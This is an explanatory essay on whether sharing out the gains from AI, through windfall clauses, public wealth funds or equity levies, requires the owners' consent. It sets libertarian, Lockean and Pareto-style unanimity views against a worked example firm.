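# Does sharing out the gains from AI require the owners' consent?

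## The gains, the ways of sharing them and the kinds of consent

The owners of AI firms stand to become very rich if advanced AI is as profitable as its developers expect. These owners, or asset holders, have a legal claim on a firm's value: they are founders, employees with shares, investors and funds. Their AI gains are the profits and rises in share value they receive from advanced AI. Politicians, economists and some of the firms have proposed ways of sharing part of those gains with everyone else, and the proposals differ in how much say the owners get. Some rely on firms to give voluntarily, while others have the state take a share by law, whether or not the owners agree. Whether sharing is legitimate only if the owners agree is a question for political philosophy and for normative economics, which studies what economic policy ought to be. It is an old question about tax and property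 that AI raises again, with very large sums involved.

Sharing the gains from AI became a practical matter in the United States during 2026. On 6 April OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a set of policy ideas that included a public wealth fund, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In June President Trump talked of making the public partners in the AI firms, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). By July OpenAI was in very early talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*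 (2026). An investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" than a real sharing of benefits. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded "JUST. TAX. THEM.", which, unlike a gift, would not require OpenAI's consent.

Much of the interest in such schemes comes from a forecast that AI will move income from labour to capital, from people who earn wages to people who own things. In rich countries, capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of national income. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that this share has not simply grown as the rich saved more because workers and machines depend on each other. A third hammer adds little when a person has two hands, so accumulating capital lowers what each unit of it earns and raises wages. If machines could do all the work, robots would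 stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income would head towards 100%. Since few people own much capital, few would receive most of that income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 that one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of publicly traded shares over 0.9. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a formal model of the economy.

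Economists dispute the forecast, and its own proponents say it holds only if AI can replace people in every essential task. Trammell and Patel allow that labour's share could even rise if human work remains a bottleneck for some important goods. Growiec and colleagues find that if AI remains a tool people use, labour keeps its share and the share going to AI shrinks towards zero. They also describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing, outside narrow uses such as coding. Even in their scenario of full automation, the income goes increasingly to whoever owns the computing hardware and the robots, not necessarily to the AI developers. Whether or not the forecast is right, the question about consent arises if even one firm's owners receive far more than they had to be promised.

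### Pledges, funds and taxes

A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI firm promises to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest setting the threshold at annual profits of about 1% of the world's total output, which they found no firm had ever reached. Firms are free to choose whether to sign, but are bound once they do.

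A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a publicly owned fund that holds shares or other assets and uses the returns for the public. Alaska's fund pays people dividends and Norway's supports public services, as Trammell and Ho note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). They distinguish such funds from universal basic capital, under which the state gives citizens assets of their own.

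A tax is a payment required by law, and it doesn't need each taxpayer's consent. Proposals for taxing AI gains range from familiar taxes on capital and wealth to new ones on computing power, robots or tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. An equity levy is a tax that a company pays in its own shares instead of cash.

*Democratising AI* (2023) places the windfall clause between philanthropy, which is an unreliable way to redistribute wealth, and taxation, which may not be enough if a few AI firms make monopoly profits. The clause also falls between the two on consent, because firms join voluntarily but are then obliged to pay.

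A public wealth fund has no such fixed place, because the term describes who holds the shares but not how the fund got them. A government that wanted one for AI could fill it by gift, purchase or levy. There are over 100 of these funds, with more than $10 trillion between them, according to The Fulcrum.

OpenAI's 5% would be a gift, since the government would pay no cash for it. Norway's fund uses the state's oil revenue to buy shares and other assets from willing sellers. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would use a levy, a one-time 50% tax paid in the stock of the largest AI companies, as his Senate office explains in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans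 more control over AI*, that Altman "was not enthusiastic". OpenAI had itself proposed a public wealth fund, but Altman could consistently dislike this way of funding one.

When a fund buys shares, every seller consents, but somebody has to supply the money, and Fortune (2026) lists its source among the questions that any American fund would have to answer. If the money comes from general taxation, the compulsory payment falls on taxpayers at large instead of AI owners. A fund that pays the full market price also benefits only from later growth, because the seller keeps whatever the shares gained before the sale. A purchase after the boom therefore shares out very little of the boom's gains.

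### Legitimacy, justice and consent

Legitimacy is the right to impose a rule or a transfer, while justice concerns whether the resulting distribution is right. Either is possible without the other. A dictator who seized an AI firm's shares and handed them out as the best theory of justice required would produce a just distribution with no right to impose it. An elected parliament that set the tax on AI gains far too low or far too high might be acting within its rights and still produce an unjust result.

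Consent matters first of all for legitimacy. If OpenAI's owners freely gave 5% of the company to the US government, nobody could complain that the state had robbed them, but one could still ask why Americans should receive the money and Kenyans none of it. O'Keefe and colleagues address this when they note that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that levies them, whereas a windfall clause could spread money across the world. They also list political legitimacy among the requirements for the body that would distribute the money, and the givers' consent does not give it that legitimacy.

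"Consent" itself covers several things, and a good deal of the disagreement about AI gains comes from people meaning different ones.

Actual consent is agreement that a person or firm has in fact given, for instance by signing a windfall clause. A firm can consent without the agreement of all its owners, as when its directors approve a gift of shares that some shareholders oppose. People who buy shares arguably accept that directors will decide such things, but that means they have agreed to a procedure, not to the gift.

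Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who holds possessions under a government, or merely travels on its highways, has tacitly agreed to obey its laws. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Hume was thinking of poor people who could not afford to leave their country. An investment fund deciding where to put $10 billion has much more choice, and Trammell and Patel stress that capital moves between countries far more easily than workers do. Tacit consent is therefore more plausible for investors than for most citizens. It is less clear whether investors consent to the tax rates in force on the day they invest or to the government's standing power to change those rates.

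Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under specified conditions. The best-known condition is ignorance of one's own position. People would choose rules for sharing AI gains without knowing whether they would turn out to be founders or laid-off translators. Nobody has agreed to anything in such a case, and Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Defenders of hypothetical consent mostly accept this. They use the imagined agreement to test whether a rule is fair to everyone, and justify the rule by its fairness.

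Democratic authorisation is approval by elected representatives under a constitution, in place of each owner's agreement. An owner who voted against a tax has not consented to it, even if it was democratically authorised. Locke nevertheless treated such authorisation as a form of consent. He held that the state may not tax a man's property without "his own consent", and then explained that this meant the consent of the majority. Altman wrote in July 2026, in a line that Axios quotes, that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" for AI, but a person can believe that and still refuse consent to a particular rule.

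Timing matters for all of these. Before firms invest, nobody knows which will win, so a firm that promises to share its winnings takes on only a small chance of a large payment. Once the gains arrive, the winner knows it has won, and the same promise costs it the full amount. This is why the earlier paper *The Windfall Clause* (2019) presents the clause as an *ex ante* commitment, one that firms make before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. Timing matters in a similar way for a tax, because investors who knew about it when they put money in could have stayed out to avoid it, while those who learn of it only after the firm has succeeded had no such chance.

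### The example firm

These distinctions are easier to apply to a hypothetical company. Investors put $100 billion into an AI firm that has a 10% chance of success and will return nothing if it fails. They could earn 8% elsewhere at no risk, so they would invest only if they expected an average return of at least 8% across success and failure.

If an investment has a nine in ten chance of paying nothing, it must pay $1.08 trillion ($108 billion ÷ 0.10) when it succeeds for the average payoff to be $108 billion. This $1.08 trillion is the required return, the payoff investors needed to expect from a success in order to invest, including payment for the risk of losing everything. Someone who put $100 billion into each of ten such firms would, with average luck, lose nine of the stakes and collect $1.08 trillion from the survivor. That is an overall return of 8% on the $1 trillion invested,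 even though the successful stake pays 10.8 times what was put in.

The firm succeeds and turns out to be worth $3 trillion. The surplus, which economists call economic rent, is the amount the owners receive beyond the required return.

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Money invested | $100 billion |
| Chance of success | 10% |
| Payoff on failure | Nothing |
| Average return investors want | 8% |
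| Required return, paid on success | $1.08 trillion |
| Value of the firm on success | $3 trillion |
| Surplus | $1.92 trillion |

The surplus is considerably smaller than the accounting profit. The accounting profit is $2.9 trillion, which is $3 trillion minus the original stake, but investors needed $980 billion of that in return for their money and the risk.

With these numbers, a gift of 5% of the shares is worth $150 billion. If the owners promise it before investing, it costs them $15 billion on average, because there is a 90% chance they will never have to pay. A 50% equity levy takes $1.5 trillion and leaves the owners with the same amount, which is still more than the required return. If the firm had succeeded but been worth only $1.08 trillion, the same levy would have taken $540 billion, all of it out of the required return, and investors who expected this would not have invested.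 So a transfer without consent can take only surplus, but whether it does depends on how much the firm ends up being worth as well as on the rate.

The example has a single period, so the 8% covers the whole life of the investment. At 8% a year for five years, the required return would be about $1.47 trillion. Using a single period also removes the difference between a year's profits, on which a windfall clause depends, and the value of shares, on which an equity levy depends. The example also ignores sales of shares. Someone who bought late, at a price that already reflected success, may have received no surplus because the earlier holder took it.

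The investors are also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff and value a certain $108 the same as a 10% chance of $1,080. Investors who dislike risk would want more than $1.08 trillion, which would shrink the surplus.

The result depends more than it seems to on two further assumptions. The first is that everybody knows the chance of success was 10%. At 5% the required return would be $2.16 trillion, and at 3.6% it would be the full $3 trillion, with no surplus left. A tax authority looking at a successful firm cannot observe those odds, and the owners have every reason to recall a low chance of success. The second assumption is that investors planned on a success worth $1.08 trillion and the rest came as a surprise. Suppose instead that they had expected success to bring either $0.2 trillion or $1.96 trillion, with equal chances. The average is again $1.08 trillion,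 but the prospect of the larger figure helped persuade them to invest, so a state that treated everything above $1.08 trillion as surplus would take some of the required return.

The simple version divides the $3 trillion into $1.08 trillion that investors needed to be able to expect and $1.92 trillion that they did not need to. The question for each view of consent is which part, if any, may be shared without the owners' agreement.

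## The view that owners must agree because the gains are theirs

Libertarians hold that the whole $3 trillion belongs to the firm's owners, so nobody may share out any of it unless they agree. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for this in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He began from the claim that people have rights that nobody may violate, even to bring about a better result overall. Someone may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. But on this view, if the state takes money from an investor to help a laid-off translator, one person loses and another gains, and there is no larger being called society that has made a sacrifice for its own good. Nozick concluded that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces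 their contracts.

Nozick objects only to compulsory sharing. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, pointed out that he could hardly object if citizens unanimously asked the government to withhold part of their income for redistribution. She also complained that he never explained why forcing the unwilling to pay violates their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* finds an explanation in his premise that persons are separate. But his main opponent, John Rawls, shared that premise and defended redistribution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls inferred from it that society's rules must be ones that everyone would agree to under suitable conditions, while Nozick inferred that nobody may impose a loss on one person for another's sake. The premise alone therefore doesn't show that each owner must actually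 consent.

### Entitlement and the basketball player

Nozick's entitlement theory of property has three parts. Justice in acquisition covers how a person comes to own something that nobody owned before. Justice in transfer covers how things pass from one owner to another, for example by sale or gift. Rectification covers what must happen when somebody has broken either rule. On this theory, a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to their holdings under these rules, however unequal the result.

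The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of why judging a distribution requires knowing its history as well as the incomes. Three people, A, B and C, could have incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or of 4, 22 and 13, or of 20, 8 and 8. Someone who wants the largest total will choose the second distribution, and someone who wants equality will choose the first. But A might be B's slave in the second, be subject to something like slavery for one week a month in the first, and be free only in the third.

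Nozick never spelled out what counts as just acquisition or just transfer, and relied on his readers' intuitions. Readers have firm intuitions about seizing a neighbour's goat, but much less firm ones about training an AI model on a stranger's blog.

Nozick used the example of Wilt Chamberlain, a great basketball player of the time, to show why a clean history should be enough. Suppose that everyone starts with a share the reader thinks just, perhaps an equal one. A million fans then each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to see him play, which leaves him with $250,000 and far more than anybody else. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. People who stayed at home still have everything they had before. If the starting point was just and nobody did anything wrong afterwards, it is hard to say what made the result unjust. Yet a government committed to the original pattern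 would have to take back some of the money, and step in again after the next season.

The example firm fits Nozick's story fairly well, since its investors put in their own money and its customers valued the product more than the money they paid for it. The story also shows why a libertarian thinks the distinction between the required return and the surplus doesn't matter. Chamberlain might have been willing to play for $50,000, which would make the other $200,000 he received surplus. But Nozick's argument depends only on whether the fans paid freely, not on the least Chamberlain would have accepted.

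Nozick's Chamberlain argument assumes that the starting distribution gave people complete control of their money, including the right to pass it on untaxed. Rawls denied this, holding that people acquire their property "on the known condition that certain transfers and redistributions will be made". If everyone knew from the start that the state would tax such earnings at 30%, Chamberlain had no right to expect to keep that share. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies on Nozick's behalf that a state aiming at a pattern of distribution has to keep changing its rules as the economy changes, and so will break some of the expectations it created. This is a good objection to a one-time levy on firms that have already succeeded, but a much weaker one to a tax that was in place before anyone invested.

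### Taxes as forced labour

Nozick also argued that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor". The Fraser Institute's *Liberal and Socialist Conceptions of Distributive Justice* (2023) explains that he meant the two are morally equivalent, not literally the same. He thought taking what someone earns in five hours was like making that person work five hours for somebody else. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), he compared a person who likes films, and must earn the price of a ticket, with one who likes sunsets, which are free. Most people would think it wrong to make the sunset-watcher work for the needy, so Nozick asked why it was acceptable to take the film-goer's ticket money for the same purpose. He concluded that redistribution gives other people a property right in the taxpayer. Michael Sandel, in *Justice*, describes the idea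 as a scale from taking a person's earnings (taxation), through taking their labour, to taking the whole person (slavery).

This argument suits salaries better than AI gains. The investors in the example firm worked the same hours whether it turned out to be worth $1.08 trillion or $3 trillion, so a levy on the surplus takes no extra hours from them. Nozick did say that seizing profits makes others part-owners of a person, but the comparison of hours doesn't explain why. He could have said that the investors once worked for the money they put in, but that explanation fits the original $100 billion better than its growth. The Chamberlain example better supports owners of capital because it depends on free exchange, not effort.

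*Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights* defends the "somewhat controversial" view that fully owning an object does not include a right to the income from it. If so, a tax on the firm's profits might be compatible with full ownership of its shares, but an equity levy would not be, because it takes the shares themselves. According to Richard Salsman, Nozick later amended his claim about forced labour and endorsed inheritance taxes, though in 2001 he called rumours that he had abandoned libertarianism "much exaggerated".

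### The state and the private robber

Michael Huemer, another American philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion from everyday morality. In *Is Taxation Theft?*, he imagines that he runs a charity for the poor, that donations fall short, and that he makes up the difference by pointing a gun at well-off people in the street. Almost everyone would call that robbery, however well he spent the money. Huemer holds the state to the same standard, which would bar a government from taking an investor's shares to help the poor, just as it bars a private person.

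Many people would reply that the rich owe the state something, because they could not have made their money without its courts, roads and research. In *Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?* (2017), Huemer answers by imagining that someone forces you to buy yarn every month, which you knit into sweaters and sell at a profit. You would not have the money without his yarn, but he is still extorting it from you. Huemer argues that private helpers have no claim on the profits either if they have received what they agreed to work for. A truck driver who delivers parts to a factory for a fixed fee can't later demand a share when the product sells well. That argument covers an AI firm's employees and suppliers, but not anyone whose work the firm used without an agreement.

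Huemer also considers the possibility that some taxes are necessary to keep society from collapsing. Suppose a woman hot-wires a stranger's car to get a dying man to hospital and then takes it for a drive in the mountains. The emergency may excuse the first trip but not the second. Similarly, a state's need to tax people to pay for its police does not permit it to tax them for other purposes.

Huemer's conclusion is nevertheless weaker than Nozick's, because on his view the owners' refusal is a strong reason against a transfer but not an absolute bar to it. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2013), he says that other people's needs may override a person's rights if those needs are important enough. A levy without consent could therefore be justified even though it would violate the owners' rights. A somewhat better use for the money would not be enough to justify it, but the need of tens of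 millions of people left destitute by AI might well be.

### Locke's majority and Epstein's forced exchanges

Libertarians often draw on John Locke, who gave owners less of a veto than his language suggests. In his *Second Treatise*, a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, but may not take one penny of the soldier's money. Locke argued that a person has no real property in something if another may rightfully take it at will. Yet he counted the majority's consent to a tax as the taxpayer's own, because each person who joins a political community agrees in advance to be outvoted. He reasoned that people form the community by unanimous agreement, but that a single body can move in only one direction. If every later decision also needed everyone's agreement, illness, business and conflicting interests would prevent any decision at all.

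An AI investor who loses a vote on a levy has therefore consented to it in Locke's sense, if the investor ever consented to join the political society. Locke also required laws to serve the good of the people and not to vary "in particular cases", with "one rule for rich and poor". He described taxes as each person's share of the cost of maintaining a government that protects them, which is very different from funding a dividend for the whole population. Senator Sanders's proposed levy would meet Locke's requirement of consent if Congress passed it. A Lockean could still object that it singles out the largest AI companies, or that its purpose goes beyond the cost of government.

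Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, thought Locke too trusting. His essay *Taxation in a Lockean World* opens with Locke's passage on majority consent, but his book *Takings* (1985) replaces consent with "an explicit and rigorous theory of forced exchanges". The economist Edward Foster (1987) explained in a review that Epstein feared tacit consent would let a greedy government take more than people wished to give. Under Epstein's theory, the government may take property for public use even if the owner objects, but it must give back something of at least equal value. The payment need not be in cash. For example, a landowner who is forbidden by law to put up a large sign benefits because the neighbours can't put one up either.

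Under this rule the state can take half of the example firm without the owners' consent, but it must pay them $1.5 trillion. The owners lose control of the shares but keep all their wealth, as they would in a sale at the market price. Epstein used a wider definition of a taking than the Supreme Court's, and regarded excess profits taxes and progressive income taxes as takings without compensation. His rule therefore removes the owners' veto but doesn't let anyone share the gains they already have.

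Foster thought that Epstein's own reasoning allowed more. Many well-off people want the poor to have help but would prefer somebody else to pay for it. If 10,000 of them each promise $100 on condition that all the others do the same, each person's $100 secures $1 million for the poor. A compulsory tax has the same effect, and it compensates these taxpayers in kind by achieving something they wanted. The same would apply to an AI investor who would gladly give up 5% if every rival did too. The tax would not compensate an investor with no interest in the poor, and Foster admitted that it coerces such people. But Foster saw no logical difference between this and national defence, where Epstein accepted that people must pay even if they oppose a war.

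### People whom AI leaves worse off

In the basketball story, people who stay at home lose nothing, but a translator who never buys an AI subscription may lose her livelihood. Nozick's theory accounts for some effects on bystanders through the Lockean proviso, a condition he adapted from Locke. Under it, a person can't gain a permanent right to a previously unowned thing if this makes others who can no longer use it worse off, unless he compensates them. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore may not charge whatever he likes, even if it became the only one because the others dried up.

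Owning something others desperately need is not in itself a breach. Nozick described a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Patients who can't meet those terms are no worse off than if he had never made it, and others could get the same chemicals. An AI firm is like this researcher to the extent that its rivals can also get the chips, electricity and data it uses. If it bought up the whole supply of something people needed to live, it would be more like the owner of the water hole.

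Two people may invent the same thing independently, and a patent for the first then deprives the second of something that person would have had anyway. Nozick held that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their own inventions, and suggested that patents should expire after roughly the time others would have needed to make the discovery independently. If the example firm's rivals were one year behind, a twenty-year patent would give it far too much, and part of the $3 trillion would come from a monopoly the owners had no right to. But the remedy would be to let the rivals compete, which would lower the firm's value without giving the public any of its shares.

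Nozick didn't discuss the harder question of whether the proviso would apply if AI made most labour worthless. Lost wages alone would not breach it, because he explicitly excluded the harm that people do to a seller when they acquire materials, make the same product and compete. Workers sell labour and the AI firm sells a substitute for it, so on this point the firm has done no more wrong than the car makers who put stables out of business.

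The displaced workers would still need something to live on. If nobody owned any land, a person could gather food, hunt and graze animals. Where all the land has an owner, most people make up for that loss by selling their labour. If nobody wanted to buy it, people with no savings and no help would be worse off than if the land had stayed open to all. Nozick accepted, in a note on the French socialist Charles Fourier, that anyone for whom civilisation has been a net loss is owed compensation. The example of the dried-up water holes suggests that the proviso can be breached even when the owners are not at fault. So AI could lead to a breach if it left people destitute in a world where others owned everything.

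Even then, Nozick's theory would give them little. Compensation only has to make them as well off as they would be without private property, a level he considered very low compared with life in a productive market economy. AI might also make food and medicine so cheap that modest charity would keep everybody above that level. The obligation would presumably fall on all owners of land and natural resources, not especially on the AI firm's shareholders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, owners who acquired their holdings justly would have to pay compensation but not surrender those holdings. That could support a compulsory payment for subsistence but not a 50% equity levy. Other libertarians ask for more. Eric Mack's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* (2026) cites a more demanding proviso by Fabian Wendt.

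### Wrongly acquired inputs

These arguments apply only to what the owners acquired justly. If A stole B's goat, the state may make A return it without A's consent, because the goat was never A's. Similarly, an AI firm that had used stolen computers, or books it had no right to copy, would owe something to the people it had wronged. Whether real AI firms have done such things is a separate question.

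It is difficult to say how much the firm would owe, because rectification aims to give people the holdings they would have had without the wrong. If the writers would have sold the firm a licence, they may be owed its price, perhaps a few billion dollars. If they would have insisted on shares, they may be owed part of the $3 trillion. If they would have refused any deal, the firm might never have succeeded. Nozick gave no formula for choosing between these answers. In each case the money belongs to the victims, so a public wealth fund would have a claim only if it were acting for them.

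Older injustices, such as slavery and the seizure of land, are even harder to trace. Nozick allowed that it might be proper to address these roughly, by taxing groups that are probably better off because of past wrongs and paying groups that are probably worse off. As Sandel stresses, the aim would be to redress those wrongs, not to increase equality for its own sake. This is probably the broadest basis for compulsory transfers in Nozick's theory. The $100 billion invested in the example firm came from fortunes that may derive partly from past injustices, but the same is true of fortunes in property or oil, so this reasoning doesn't justify singling out the gains from AI.

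### Companies as creations of law

An AI investor also differs from Chamberlain in owning something that the law helped to create. Company law lets people form a corporation, a legal person that owns assets, signs contracts and outlives its founders. It also gives shareholders limited liability, so they can lose only the money they put in. Suppose the example firm had failed after causing $500 billion of damage. Its investors would have lost their $100 billion, but the victims would have had no claim on the investors' other wealth. If the state provides such valuable protection, it seems reasonable for it to set the price, which might include a share of the gains.

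Libertarians reply that people could create most features of a corporation by contract. Robert Hessen argued this in *In Defense of the Corporation* (1979). Investors can pool their money under agreed rules, and a lender who accepts that only the company's assets stand behind a loan has agreed to limited liability. Huemer answers the broader claim that the state creates all property with the example of a hermit who builds a hut beyond the reach of any government. He argues that the hermit still owns the hut in some basic sense, and that a passing stranger who painted it for fun would wrong him. The law may settle details, such as how low aircraft may fly over a house, but Huemer denies that this lets the state declare that whatever it wants to collect is its own property.

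The argument from contract works for lenders, employees and customers, but not for strangers. Someone injured by a company's product may never have dealt with the company, so limited liability protects the shareholders at that person's expense. A consistent libertarian should want either to abolish this protection or to make shareholders pay for it. Either way, the amount shareholders should owe would depend on the damage the firm might do, not on how profitable it became. Huemer also counts copyright among the "controversial alleged property rights", so a firm whose value depends on copyright has a weaker property claim than the hermit.

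Forming a corporation is also voluntary, unlike buying yarn from an extortionist. A state could announce that every new AI corporation must give it 5% of the shares, and founders who disliked the terms could form a partnership instead. Huemer could answer that the state uses force to prevent rival legal systems, so its terms are those of a monopolist. But even if that answer fails, the condition binds only founders who knew about it when they chose to incorporate. If a state set no condition when a company incorporated, it can't later claim that the owners agreed to hand over half the company.

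### What the owners of the example firm may keep

If the example firm acquired everything it owns justly, Nozick's theory gives its owners a right to all $3 trillion, including the $1.92 trillion surplus over the $1.08 trillion they needed to expect in order to invest. They may promise 5% of the shares before they invest or give away the same shares, worth $150 billion, once they have succeeded. A public fund may buy shares from any owner who wants to sell, as long as it doesn't raise the money by taxing people who object. Under this theory, an equity levy of 50% ($1.5 trillion) or even 1% ($30 billion) would wrong the owners, even if an elected parliament had voted for the levy.

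## The view that a change is legitimate only if everyone could accept it

Nozick gave owners a veto over sharing their gains because he thought the gains were theirs. Another tradition, held mostly by economists, gives everybody a veto, including people who own nothing. On this view, a change is legitimate only if each person could accept it for their own reasons. This protects the owners of AI firms against a levy that leaves them poorer, but it may also protect workers against an AI system that takes their jobs.

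The tradition's usual test comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Since nobody loses, nobody has a selfish reason to object. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock therefore treat the test as equivalent to unanimous consent.

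Few real changes meet this standard. Suppose that AI brings its owners 100 and costs workers 40. The total grows by 60, but the workers lose, so this is not a Pareto improvement. It becomes one if the owners pay the workers 50, which leaves the owners 50 ahead and the workers 10 ahead. Any payment between 40 and 100 would leave both sides better off.

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. The owners in the example could, so AI passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if they pay nothing. The test is a reasonable way to judge whether the total has grown, but a worker who has lost 40 has not consented just because somebody could have paid her.

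Even the total depends on how economists measure the losses. A translator might want $500,000 to give up her profession but have only $20,000 to spend on keeping it, so an economist who asks what she would pay will record a much smaller loss than one who asks what she would accept. The economists Glick and Lozada argue that all such tests favour wealthy people and firms, partly because the results depend on who already owns what.

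### The baseline decides who has the veto

Whether the payment of 50 counts as a Pareto improvement depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares it.

| Situation | Owners | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 0 | 0 |
| AI, no payment | 100 | −40 |
| AI, owners pay workers 50 | 50 | 10 |

Both groups do better in the last row than they did before AI. If the right starting point is before AI, the firm needs the workers' consent to deploy it, and they can refuse until the firm offers them at least 40. But the owners do worse in the last row than in the middle one. If the right starting point is after the firm has deployed AI, the state needs the owners' consent to tax them, and they can refuse to pay anything.

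Pareto's test gives no basis for choosing between these baselines, and it is easy to adopt one without noticing. Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the houses nearby. They suggest that everyone could agree to tax the neighbours and use the money to compensate the factory's owners for installing a smoke-cleaning device, because the neighbours would gain more from clean air than they paid in tax. But this assumes that the factory was entitled to pollute. If the neighbours had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay for the device or buy their permission. The AI equivalent of the neighbours' tax would be workers paying the firm to hold its product back. They couldn't afford to, because they would save only 40 and the firm would want at least 100.

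Most legal systems give neither workers nor owners a veto. For example, a translator can't block a cheaper competitor, nor can a shareholder block a tax. Anyone who thinks that taxing AI requires unanimous consent needs a reason why deploying it doesn't. Libertarians have one, but it comes from their theory of property rather than from the value of consent.

### What it would take to protect every worker

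Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, use a baseline that favours workers. In their model of the economy, they start from wages before an improvement in AI and look for taxes that leave no group of workers worse off. The model has three groups. AI can replace some workers, such as translators. Others, such as software architects, both build AI and use it. The rest, such as nurses and managers, don't build AI but become more productive by working with it. As AI improves, the translators' wages fall because they can't charge more than the AI that does the same work. The nurses' wages rise in line with the economy and the architects' wages rise faster.

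A simple version of the model has only translators and architects, in equal numbers, and only the architects can build AI. Each worker earns $50,000 when firms first adopt it. By the time AI is four times as productive, translators earn $25,000 and architects $100,000. A 25% tax on the architects would bring the translators back to $50,000 and leave the architects with $75,000, so everyone would be at least as well off as before. When AI is sixteen times as productive, wages are $12,500 and $200,000, and a tax of just under 19% is enough. The rate needed to protect the translators rises at first and later falls, because the architects' income eventually grows faster than the translators' losses.

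These results assume that people work the same amount however heavily the state taxes them. Some architects might instead work less or move abroad, which would leave less to share. The basic model also assumes that competition among AI producers leaves them no profit, so the winners who pay are well-paid workers, not owners.

Jackson and Kanik then model a single firm controlling AI. At first its profits are too small to cover the translators' losses, so the state must tax the architects as well. In one simulation, profits alone covered the losses only once AI was about six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. The owners have no veto, because the model requires only that the firm's profit after tax not fall below zero. Taking the whole profit does no damage in the model because nobody had to invest in advance, but investors in the example firm would not have risked $100 billion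 on those terms.

### Wicksell's rule for taxes

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell applied the idea of unanimous consent to taxation in an 1896 essay, which appeared in English in 1958 as *A New Principle of Just Taxation*. Cafe Hayek quotes a passage in which he calls it a "blatant injustice" to make people pay for something that does not further their interests. As a practical way to make taxes as just as possible, he wanted parliament to vote on each public project together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to go ahead only if almost everyone agreed.

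Suppose a dam costs 90 and is worth 60 to Anna, 40 to Ben and 10 to Carl. If each must pay 30, Anna and Ben will outvote Carl, who then loses 20. If Carl has a veto, the others have to find a better way to divide the cost. They could charge Anna 50, Ben 33 and Carl 7, and all three would gain. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) describes this as an application of the benefit principle, under which people pay for public services according to what they get from them. If a project's benefits are smaller than its costs, no division will satisfy everyone and the project fails, as it should.

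A single stubborn voter could also block a good project. Wicksell therefore relaxed his rule to a majority of three quarters or seven eighths, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*, and accepted that some people would then pay for things they did not want.

A tax on AI owners to fund a dividend for the whole population would probably fail under this rule if the owners could block it, since they would pay far more than they received. But Wicksell thought taxation by consent gives just results only if property is already justly distributed, and he supported reforms of property and inheritance to achieve that. His rule therefore protects AI owners only if their holdings are just, and it provides no way to judge that.

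Vaubel (2018), in *Justifications for Redistribution*, concludes that governments should rely as far as possible on arguments that show a benefit to everyone, including those who pay more than they receive. One possible benefit for AI owners is insurance.

### Agreeing on the rules in advance

Buchanan and Tullock moved the requirement of unanimity from individual policies to the constitution. They saw that if everyone must agree to a decision, each person can withhold something the others need and can't get elsewhere. If 1,000 shareholders must all sign a deal worth $100 million to them in total, any of them can demand most of the money for a signature. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the book, sets out two costs to consider when choosing a voting rule. One is the harm a person can expect from other people's decisions, which falls as more people must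 agree and reaches zero when everyone must. The other is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. A rational person will want the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs, and for many decisions that rule will fall well short of unanimity.

People can agree on a rule for choosing policies even though they will disagree about the policies that follow, because they don't yet know which side they will be on. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains, Buchanan thought they would agree unanimously to let later policies pass without unanimity. A theory based on consent can therefore justify a tax that AI owners oppose, because they could have accepted the procedure that produced it.

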